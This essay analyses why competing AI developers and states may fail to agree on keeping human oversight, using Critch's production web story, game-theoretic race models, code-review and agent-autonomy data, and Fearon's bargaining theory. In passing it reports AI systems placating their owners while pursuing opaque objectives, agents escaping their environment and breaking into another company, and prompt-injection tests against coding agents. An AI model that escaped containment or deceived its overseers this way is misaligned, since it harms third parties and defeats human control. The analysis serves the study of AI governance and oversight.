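# Why rival AI developers and states may fail to agree on keeping humans in control

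## The problem and the debate it came from

Companies and states that build advanced AI can gain on their rivals by letting AI systems act with less human review. Each may do so even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept that review. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a hypothetical case in which a company's board has put an automated chief executive in charge of the firm. At first the directors meet regularly with the system to check that its decisions match what they want. But the meetings take time and rival firms move faster, so the directors come to see the reviews as bureaucracy and tell the system to act more and more without review. Even if the system warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board in the industry wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement to stop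 together.

The directors in this example know what they are giving up, but they have no way to give up less without losing business to firms that give up more. Informed people disagree on whether such rivals could agree on a limit and keep to it. Much of this disagreement already appeared in the online discussion that the example comes from.

### The production web

Critch was defending a longer story he had published in March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors have advanced AI, rather than one. In the story, software firms sell management assistants, programs that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the programs can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate little fall behind, so most automate heavily,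 and the most automated negotiate and close deals faster than anyone else. These companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a network that Critch calls the production web. It grows to include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, and eventually it needs nothing from companies outside it.

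Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their payments for an audit. Because goods are plentiful and very cheap, the public has little reason to complain, and nobody can make a legal case against the firms under a consumer welfare standard. The directors can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone is sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and supply too many basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

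Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another the banks automate themselves and keep the firms' business, while governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or decline in importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and the person at the front may change several times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and posts as tkgilbert, described it in terms of roles. He argued that to explain such an outcome,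 one should look at the structure of the market (whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators) before looking at what any particular firm did.

Competition keeps the process going by favouring faster ways of producing things and eliminating slower ones, including people. If one company restores its reviews, another can overtake it. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would be enough. He suspects that it may sometimes be easier to change the direction of the whole group than that of one member, just as it can be easier to persuade a group walking to dinner to eat elsewhere than to persuade one of them to skip the meal.

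Critch wrote every variant to reach the same outcome, so the variants illustrate that the outcome is robust but do not prove it. He does not estimate how quickly the steps would follow one another. He also allows that some processes of this kind protect people, and notes policy research that has found historical precedents for races to the top, in which competition raised safety standards. Whether competition among AI developers lowers oversight is a question of fact that the story cannot settle.

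### What Christiano and Shulman replied

Critch wrote that humanity was on track to fail at bargaining unless people made significant new progress on how companies and countries with advanced AI could strike bargains, and he wanted more researchers to work on that problem. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, during this century, two or more "cultures" (such as the United States and China) would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He thought there was at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures are personal judgements with no calculation behind them.

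Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the story depended on misaligned AI. An AI system is aligned with its principal, the person or body it acts for, if it reliably tries to do what the principal wants and does not deceive them. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not sit down with the board and explain where things were heading, and how shareholders could end up with nothing if every machine in the firm worked for them. He thought a system was clearly misaligned if it kept directors content from one decision to the next while drifting ever further from what they wanted. He granted that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. But he thought that looking after human interests would put a competitor at very little disadvantage, so rivals who neglected those interests would gain ground extremely slowly.

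Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a handful of powerful governments could force AI development to slow, even at great expense, and still stay ahead of everyone else. When he wrote, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an economy of more than $40 trillion a year, and China had one of more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated in these countries. Governments of that size already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Shulman thought their leaders would want a slowdown because their own lives would be at stake, as they are in nuclear war but not in climate policy. His argument assumes that AI advisers would tell leaders the truth about the danger. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though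 he thought this unlikely. He also conceded that his reasoning would weaken if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, and in his story each board accepts slightly less of it to keep pace. Christiano calls the system that results from this process misaligned. The story gives him some support, because Critch describes the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, which does not suggest that the machines share their owners' goals.

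Christiano and Critch still have a substantive disagreement about the remedy. If Christiano is right, better methods for making AI trustworthy would remove most of the danger. If Critch is right, boards that had such methods would still use them sparingly as long as they slowed the work down. Which explanation fits better depends largely on how much effort a review takes. If a small team can review a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition is a good explanation of why the board drops the reviews. If a review takes a large share of the effort that went into building the system, the defect lies mostly in the system. Both explanations can also be true. Shulman, who sided with Christiano on the story, said that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

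### What the parties would be agreeing to keep

Human oversight means people's ability to see what an AI system does, to approve or refuse its actions, and to stop it. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. In Critch's example, the board gives up approval first but can still, for a while, dismiss its automated chief executive. In the production web scenario, regulators lose sight of what the firms are doing, and much later everyone discovers that nobody can stop them.

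Another of Critch's stories shows that human approval may provide little control by itself. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate on their own, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people decide whether to retaliate, but a malfunctioning system misinforms them and they order the retaliation their instructions call for, with the same result. So an agreement to "keep humans in control" would have to specify which human abilities it protected. A rule that required a human signature on every important action would still allow someone to sign without knowing what the action was.

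The parties to an agreement on keeping humans in control could be companies or states. Governments can enforce an agreement between companies or forbid it, but states have no authority above them with comparable power. Groups inside a state, such as an industry or a military faction, may also cut oversight without any leader deciding to. When Christiano asked what advantage a competitor would gain by ignoring human values, Critch's answer relied on subcultures of this kind, whose aims diverge from those of the leadership. The leaders of two countries might therefore sincerely agree and still not control everyone whose conduct the agreement covers.

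### Two games and an outcome

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for the position of Critch's boards. Two developers each decide whether to keep human oversight or cut it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show the value of each result to the developer who chooses the row. Its rival faces the same table.

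| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep oversight** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cut oversight** | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If its rival keeps oversight, a developer gets 5 by cutting oversight and 3 by keeping it. If the rival cuts oversight, the developer gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting is better in both cases, so both developers cut and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both kept oversight. Reassurance does not help, because a developer gains most from cutting when it is certain that its rival will keep oversight. A promise changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 2 for cutting would be enough. A developer would then get less than 3 by cutting alone and less than −1 if both cut, so keeping oversight would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

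If the 5 and the 3 are swapped, so that a developer gets 5 when both keep oversight and 3 when it cuts alone, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer now prefers to keep oversight if the other does, but still prefers to cut it if the other cuts, because 1 is better than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both keep oversight and a bad one in which both cut it. Which one occurs depends on trust. Suppose a developer believes its rival will keep oversight with probability *p*. Its average payoff is then 5*p* from keeping oversight and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from cutting it, so keeping is better when *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3*p* from keeping and 1 + 4*p* from cutting, so cutting is better whatever *p* is.

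The difference matters in practice because rivals in a stag hunt need only good evidence of each other's restraint, while rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also need a way to punish violators. Critch's remark that every board wishes the others would stop is consistent with both games, since a developer in either one is better off when its rival keeps oversight. Which game they are in depends on how much a developer would gain from being the only one to cut oversight, and on how much danger it thinks it would bring on itself by doing so. Shulman's leaders, who expect to die if the race continues, are closer to a stag hunt than Critch's directors, who expect to lose customers if they drop out.

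A bargaining failure is an outcome rather than a game, and it is worse for every party than some agreement they could have made. Two developers who both cut oversight and get 1 each have suffered a bargaining failure if they could have agreed to keep it, and either game could have led them there. Bargaining can also fail because the parties all want a limit but disagree over its terms, or because they never meet. Critch mentioned antitrust law as a reason why company boards might not. Neither game has to end badly, since a penalty can prevent that in a prisoner's dilemma and trust can prevent it in a stag hunt.

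The definition also leaves out some terrible results. If one developer would rather race than accept any terms its rivals could offer, no agreement exists that all of them prefer, so the race that follows is not a bargaining failure, however many people it harms. The same is true if the only agreement they could have reached was one that nobody could check or enforce and everyone would have broken. Anyone who blames the loss of human oversight on a bargaining failure therefore has to show that a workable agreement existed and that the parties would have been better off under it.

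## How competition reduces human oversight

People need time to check an AI system's work, and the work usually isn't used until they finish. Suppose two software firms run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each firm's agents can write 100 changes to its product a day, and its engineers can read 40. While both firms require an engineer to read every change, each releases 40 a day. Then one firm starts releasing minor changes unread, which raises its total to 70 a day. Its product improves faster, and some of the other firm's customers switch. The second firm could hire more engineers, but that is slow and expensive, so it starts releasing minor changes unread too.

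Each firm now releases 70 changes a day, including 30 that no human has read, and neither has gained on the other. Returning to full review is harder than keeping it would have been, because the firms have promised customers new features at the faster rate and employ too few engineers to read everything. A firm that restored full review alone would fall to 40 changes a day while its rival stayed at 70. The lower level of review therefore becomes normal, and a firm that wants a further advantage cuts review again. The directors in Critch's example gave up their meetings with the automated chief executive in much the same way.

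Competition does not always reduce human review. If the unread changes kept breaking the product, the first firm would lose customers, and the second would have no reason to copy it. Firms cut review more when they gain more by moving faster and when the review was preventing fewer costly mistakes.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how far precautions would fall in a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

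A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

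- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that result at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI is then safe with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so it expects just under *s* − Δ.

Undercutting is worthwhile when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1.

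With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise the safety level to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. At that level, the trailing team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing aside and slightly less than 0.2 from undercutting, so it stands aside. The leader can choose total safety without being undercut only when its lead is at least as large as *e*.

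The teams could reach these levels in small steps. Suppose both begin at total safety (*e* = 1). The trailing team drops to 0.75 and takes the lead. The original leader then drops to 0.9 and regains the lead. The trailing team drops to 0.65, the original leader drops to 0.8, and they continue until the trailing team has no precautions left and the original leader is at 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect". It ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

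Both teams may lose by racing. With *e* = 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 from the race and its rival expects 0.2. If both had kept total safety, the leader would still have won, and it would have expected 1 and its rival 0.5. The race is therefore a bargaining failure if the teams could have made and kept an agreement on total safety. With *e* = 1, the trailing team expects 0 in either case, because it sees no difference between a rival's victory and a disaster. That team gains nothing from mutual safety, so the leader would have to offer something else, such as a place in a joint project.

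### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. They assumed capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability decide most races, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams differ in little except their precautions, and in equilibrium they take none.

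If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. For µ = 2 and full enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

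| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge usually makes a two-team race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether a cut would help. But when enmity and µ are both low, a race in which every team knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own strength. Adding teams also raises the danger in most cases, because the two strongest are likely to be closer together. However, when teams know only their own strength and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

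"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Developers now publish detailed accounts of what their systems can do, so the no-information case, the safest in the paper's model, no longer describes them. The finding that more information raises the risk concerns knowledge of capabilities, and gives no reason to think that rivals would be worse off if they could inspect each other's precautions.

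### From safety to human review

Some of this changes if *s* means the amount of human review. In the model, one number stands for both the speed a team gives up and the probability that its AI is safe, so any cut that makes the team faster adds the same amount of danger. Human review doesn't always trade speed for safety this evenly. An engineer who approves a change without reading it slows the firm down and adds no safety. An automated check may be faster than a person and catch more mistakes, in which case a firm could cut human review and have fewer accidents. People would no longer see and approve what the system did, but *s* would not measure that loss.

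The model also has a single race with one finish. Real developers release new systems every few months and have small accidents, after which they can restore precautions. They also answer to customers and courts, which the model leaves out. For these reasons, the formula overstates how far developers will cut precautions. However, the teams in the model know exactly how much danger each cut adds, and a real developer that underestimates the danger will cut further than Δ/*e*.

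The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. A close race between hostile rivals should lead them to take fewer precautions, but only measurement can show how much human review firms are dropping and what they gain from it.

### Code review at one company

The most detailed measurements come from software, where AI agents already do much of the work and every change is recorded. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's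 load had doubled.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote any comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many changes as before without commenting. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance than other changes of the same size by the same author. Late in the period, the company began letting an AI tool review and approve some changes on its own. He and colleagues concluded that, since human reviewers had not become faster, the company had kept pace by letting work bypass them.

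The lower level of review does not seem to have caused early problems at the company. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss hidden defects, serious incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. If such problems take years to appear, the company will already have reorganised its work around less review.

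Much of this resembles the two firms in the opening example, including the shortage of reviewers and the change in what counts as normal. But the pressure came from a target set inside the company, and the researchers did not study whether the company was responding to a competitor's speed. They do mention that other firms were pushing in the same direction. Shopify had made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase had dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so other firms may have changed less.

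### How users supervise agents

Individual users have made similar choices. Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions set the agent to approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

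Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. On this reading, they kept two of the three abilities that make up human oversight, seeing what the agent does and stopping it, but gave up approving each step. The reasons for the interruptions weaken this reading somewhat. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those users were mostly managing the work, and the figures do not measure how often anyone caught something dangerous.

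In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users for approval by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Business teams that used it completed about 25% more code changes, though the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways. Anthropic argued that the change removed little real review, because users had been approving 97% of the requests.

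To test this, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one harmless request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

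The company collected these figures on its own product, and the testers had none of their own projects at stake. Still, the gap is large, and it supports the point that human review does not guarantee safety. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would have preserved oversight that failed six times out of seven. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They seem to have used their judgement when a decision was worth their attention and stopped using it when they faced dozens of requests. A firm that stopped requiring approval for single commands might lose very little oversight if it still required approval for plans, but it would lose a good deal if it dropped both.

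OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well the two products resist hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model in its automated review mode, although OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards that could change the result. The two companies were therefore competing on safety as well as speed, but the safety contest was over whose automated check was better. Such competition can make products safer while people approve fewer and fewer of an agent's actions.

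### Where people are still needed

Competition protects human involvement as long as the work fails without it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents still needed frequent help. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A rival that withdrew its researchers from such tasks would have finished fewer of them.

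This protection may not last. OpenAI's agents became more successful over the same months, and each improvement weakens the commercial reason for keeping a person involved. Human attention is also becoming scarcer relative to the amount of work agents do. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Firms have an obvious reason to pay people to get stalled tasks moving, even if they neglect the separate job of checking whether an agent did something it should not have done.

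### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer may also lose customers by refusing to remove a limit on how its AI is used. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, a lawyers' account of the case, the company would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose. After the talks broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. That label, previously reserved for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut their commercial ties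 with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the first version "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. As Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* noted, the Pentagon could still replace Claude with other suppliers' products, and it planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

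On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and could forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling did not bar other parts of the government from buying it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

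The customer left, as the mechanism predicts, but it also tried to cut Anthropic off from other buyers. A private buyer that disliked the terms could normally only have taken its business elsewhere. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars. The case is therefore stronger evidence about what a government can do to a developer than about ordinary competition.

The designation may still discourage other developers from setting limits. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that could stop the model from performing tasks the Pentagon considers necessary. Any supplier that built in similar restrictions would have reason to fear the same designation.

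Anthropic kept its limits anyway, so a developer can refuse to loosen its limits under competitive pressure, at least for a time and at some loss to itself. The rulings do not establish whether a rival supplied the Pentagon on the terms that Anthropic had rejected. This matters a good deal because a customer can punish a firm's refusal by switching suppliers only if another firm accepts those terms. If every capable supplier had refused to support fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could have designated them all and still not have had the system it wanted.

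### What failures cost

Developers have a self-interested reason to keep human review, because customers leave products that harm them and an accident can take up months of work. Commercial aviation suggests that this pressure can be strong, since airlines compete without a comparable race to cut safety. Anthropic took it into account when changing Claude Code. The company left the automated check optional for large organisations at first so that their administrators could examine it, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

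The clearest recent test followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents got out of the environment in which it was running them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service on which it trained its models, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell sharply while teams adapted, and the company paused such training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepted the delay because its precautions had visibly failed, even though no rival had agreed to slow down in return.

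The delay was short, though, and did not slow the company as a whole by much. On 7 August OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, a model it had not yet released, after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI said that this was consistent with researchers moving to work that the restrictions did not cover. It released Astra in early September, about six weeks after it had shut down the training service.

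Whether such losses are enough to stop a developer from cutting oversight depends on who bears them. Suppose that dropping a review step saves a developer ten weeks in a year but adds a one-in-five chance of an accident that delays it by six weeks. The expected delay is 1.2 weeks, so the developer still gains 8.8 weeks on average. It would gain the same time even if the accident did far greater damage to someone else, and the July intrusion did harm a company that had no part in OpenAI's decisions. Courts and regulators can make the developer bear some of that damage through fines and compensation, which would work like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. But they can do this only after an accident, and only if it leaves someone able to collect.

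Fear of a rival can also outweigh an accident that everyone has seen. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who thought the race was becoming too dangerous but did not believe that any company could safely slow it alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." In the model, this view corresponds to a value of *e* close to 1, and a leader facing a rival with the same view can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows.

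## Why rivals may fail to find terms

Two rivals who both expect a race to endanger them have a reason to agree on something safer. If they race anyway, something must have kept them from agreeing. Political scientists have long faced the same puzzle about war, which destroys lives and wealth on both sides. Two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out a simple model of this puzzle and asked what could stop rational leaders from finding such a settlement.

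### Fearon's bargaining model

Imagine two states dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. Either can instead start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so neither will accept less than $30. Any split that gives both more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35, is better for both than fighting. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both parties prefer to no agreement.

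More generally, let the thing in dispute be worth 1, let *p* be state A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be what the war would cost each side. A expects *p* − *c*A from fighting, so it will not accept a smaller share. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B, so it will not let A have more than *p* + *c*B. The range between these limits has width *c*A + *c*B, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but a change in *p* moves the range without closing it.

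Fearon used this result to argue that two familiar explanations of war are not enough: that no world government stops states from fighting, and that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Neither explains why the states didn't settle, which would have spared both of them the costs of war. He found three explanations that could work. States may have private information and reasons to misstate it. What they are fighting over may be hard to divide, though he thought this less convincing. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they know what terms would suit them both but cannot trust each other to keep them.

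### Applying the model to an AI race

Suppose two states are racing to build the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. The winner gets everything in dispute, worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. The race also has a chance *d* of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement would remove this danger and divide the prize.

Each state has its own estimate of its chance of winning if no disaster occurs, *p*A for state A and *p*B for state B. A therefore expects *p*A(1 − *d*) from racing and will not accept a smaller share. B likewise needs at least *p*B(1 − *d*). They can both be satisfied only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole prize:

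(*p*A + *p*B)(1 − *d*) ≤ 1

If the two sides agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1, and any danger at all leaves room for a deal. A deal becomes harder to find when they are so optimistic that their estimates add up to more than 1, as when A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.5.

| Chance of disaster | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total | Is there a deal? |
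|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.475 | 1.045 | No |
| About 9% | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 | Only just |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.88 | Yes, with A's share between 0.48 and 0.60 |

A greater danger makes agreement easier because it makes racing worth less to both sides, but greater confidence in winning makes agreement harder. If the two sides put their own chances of winning at 0.8 and 0.7, a deal would require a danger of at least 33%. If each were certain of winning, it would require at least 50%.

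Experts' estimates of the danger fall on both sides of the 9% at which the answer changes in this example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey did not cover a race between two states, which could be more dangerous than AI development in general, but it suggests that each government could find respectable advisers on either side of 9%.

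The exact figure depends on the assumptions. "Winner takes all" corresponds to full enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner took only 80% of the prize and the loser kept 20%, the switch would come at about 6%. If both sides thought the gap between defeat and disaster was as large as the gap between victory and defeat, it would come at about 3%. But a real agreement would probably leave some danger. If it left a 5% chance of disaster, the danger from racing would have to reach about 14% before a deal became possible.

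The two sides may also disagree about how dangerous a race is, and the smallest share of the prize each will accept depends on its own estimate. Suppose A believes that a race carries a 20% chance of disaster and B believes that it carries none. A will accept 0.48 and B insists on 0.50. These shares add up to less than the whole prize, so a deal is possible, but A can get at most half. If B had shared A's fear, A could have held out for as much as 0.60. The side that fears a race more can therefore make an agreement possible, but it gets worse terms.

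### Why they might not compare notes

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances cannot both be right if they add up to more than 1. Leaders can hold such estimates because they misjudge a complicated situation or believe their own propaganda, but Fearon asked whether rational leaders could go to war without such mistakes. People who reason well from the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting difference suggests that each side knows something the other does not. Secrets alone do not explain war, because each leader knows that the other has them, and if the two compared notes they would reach the same estimate and see that a deal existed. A full explanation must also include what stops them from doing so.

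The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how rivals can fail to find terms when they disagree about who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about the forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused to make real concessions because it did not expect Japan to dare to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

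A state that had discovered a much cheaper way to train AI systems would be in a similar position. A rival that knew about the discovery would rate its own chances lower and might accept terms. But the state could prove it had made the discovery only by revealing enough of the method for the rival to copy it.

Rivals also struggle to measure each other's AI capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), point out that these can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise and often misleading. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Even an accurate measurement may soon be out of date, because steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. Goldstein makes this point about conflict between people and AI systems in *Will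 AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but it applies to human rivals too. Published test results reduce uncertainty about released products, but they reveal much less about unreleased systems, stolen research or what an army could do with either.

### Hiding fear and exaggerating strength

States have reasons to misstate their fears as well as their strength. In the earlier example, A and B put their chances of winning at 0.6 and 0.5. If both privately believe the danger is 20%, A would accept 0.48 of the prize and B would accept 0.40. But each knows that the more frightened side gets worse terms, so each tells the other that the danger is only 5%. A now demands 0.57 and B demands 0.475. These demands add up to more than the whole prize, so the talks fail even though many splits would have suited both.

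A state can also gain by exaggerating its fears. If it is behind, it benefits from persuading the state ahead to slow down, so the state ahead may dismiss a sincere warning as a tactic. Similarly, in July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change German leaders' beliefs. Fearon showed that when a state gives up nothing by making an announcement, the other side learns nothing from it, because the state would announce whatever got it the best terms.

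A state that cannot learn what its rival would accept may rationally take a chance on the talks failing. Suppose both sides agree that they are equally likely to win, and A believes that a race carries a 20% danger, so racing is worth 0.40 to it. A does not know whether B shares this fear and would accept 0.40, or sees no danger and would insist on 0.50. A can make one final offer:

- If it offers B 0.50, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.50.
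- If it offers B 0.40, a frightened B accepts and A keeps 0.60. A calm B refuses, and A gets only the 0.40 that a race is worth to it.

The lower offer is better for A on average whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to be frightened. If A puts that chance at 60%, it will make the lower offer and accept a 40% chance of a race, even though B would certainly have taken the higher offer. Fearon proved a more general version of this result for war.

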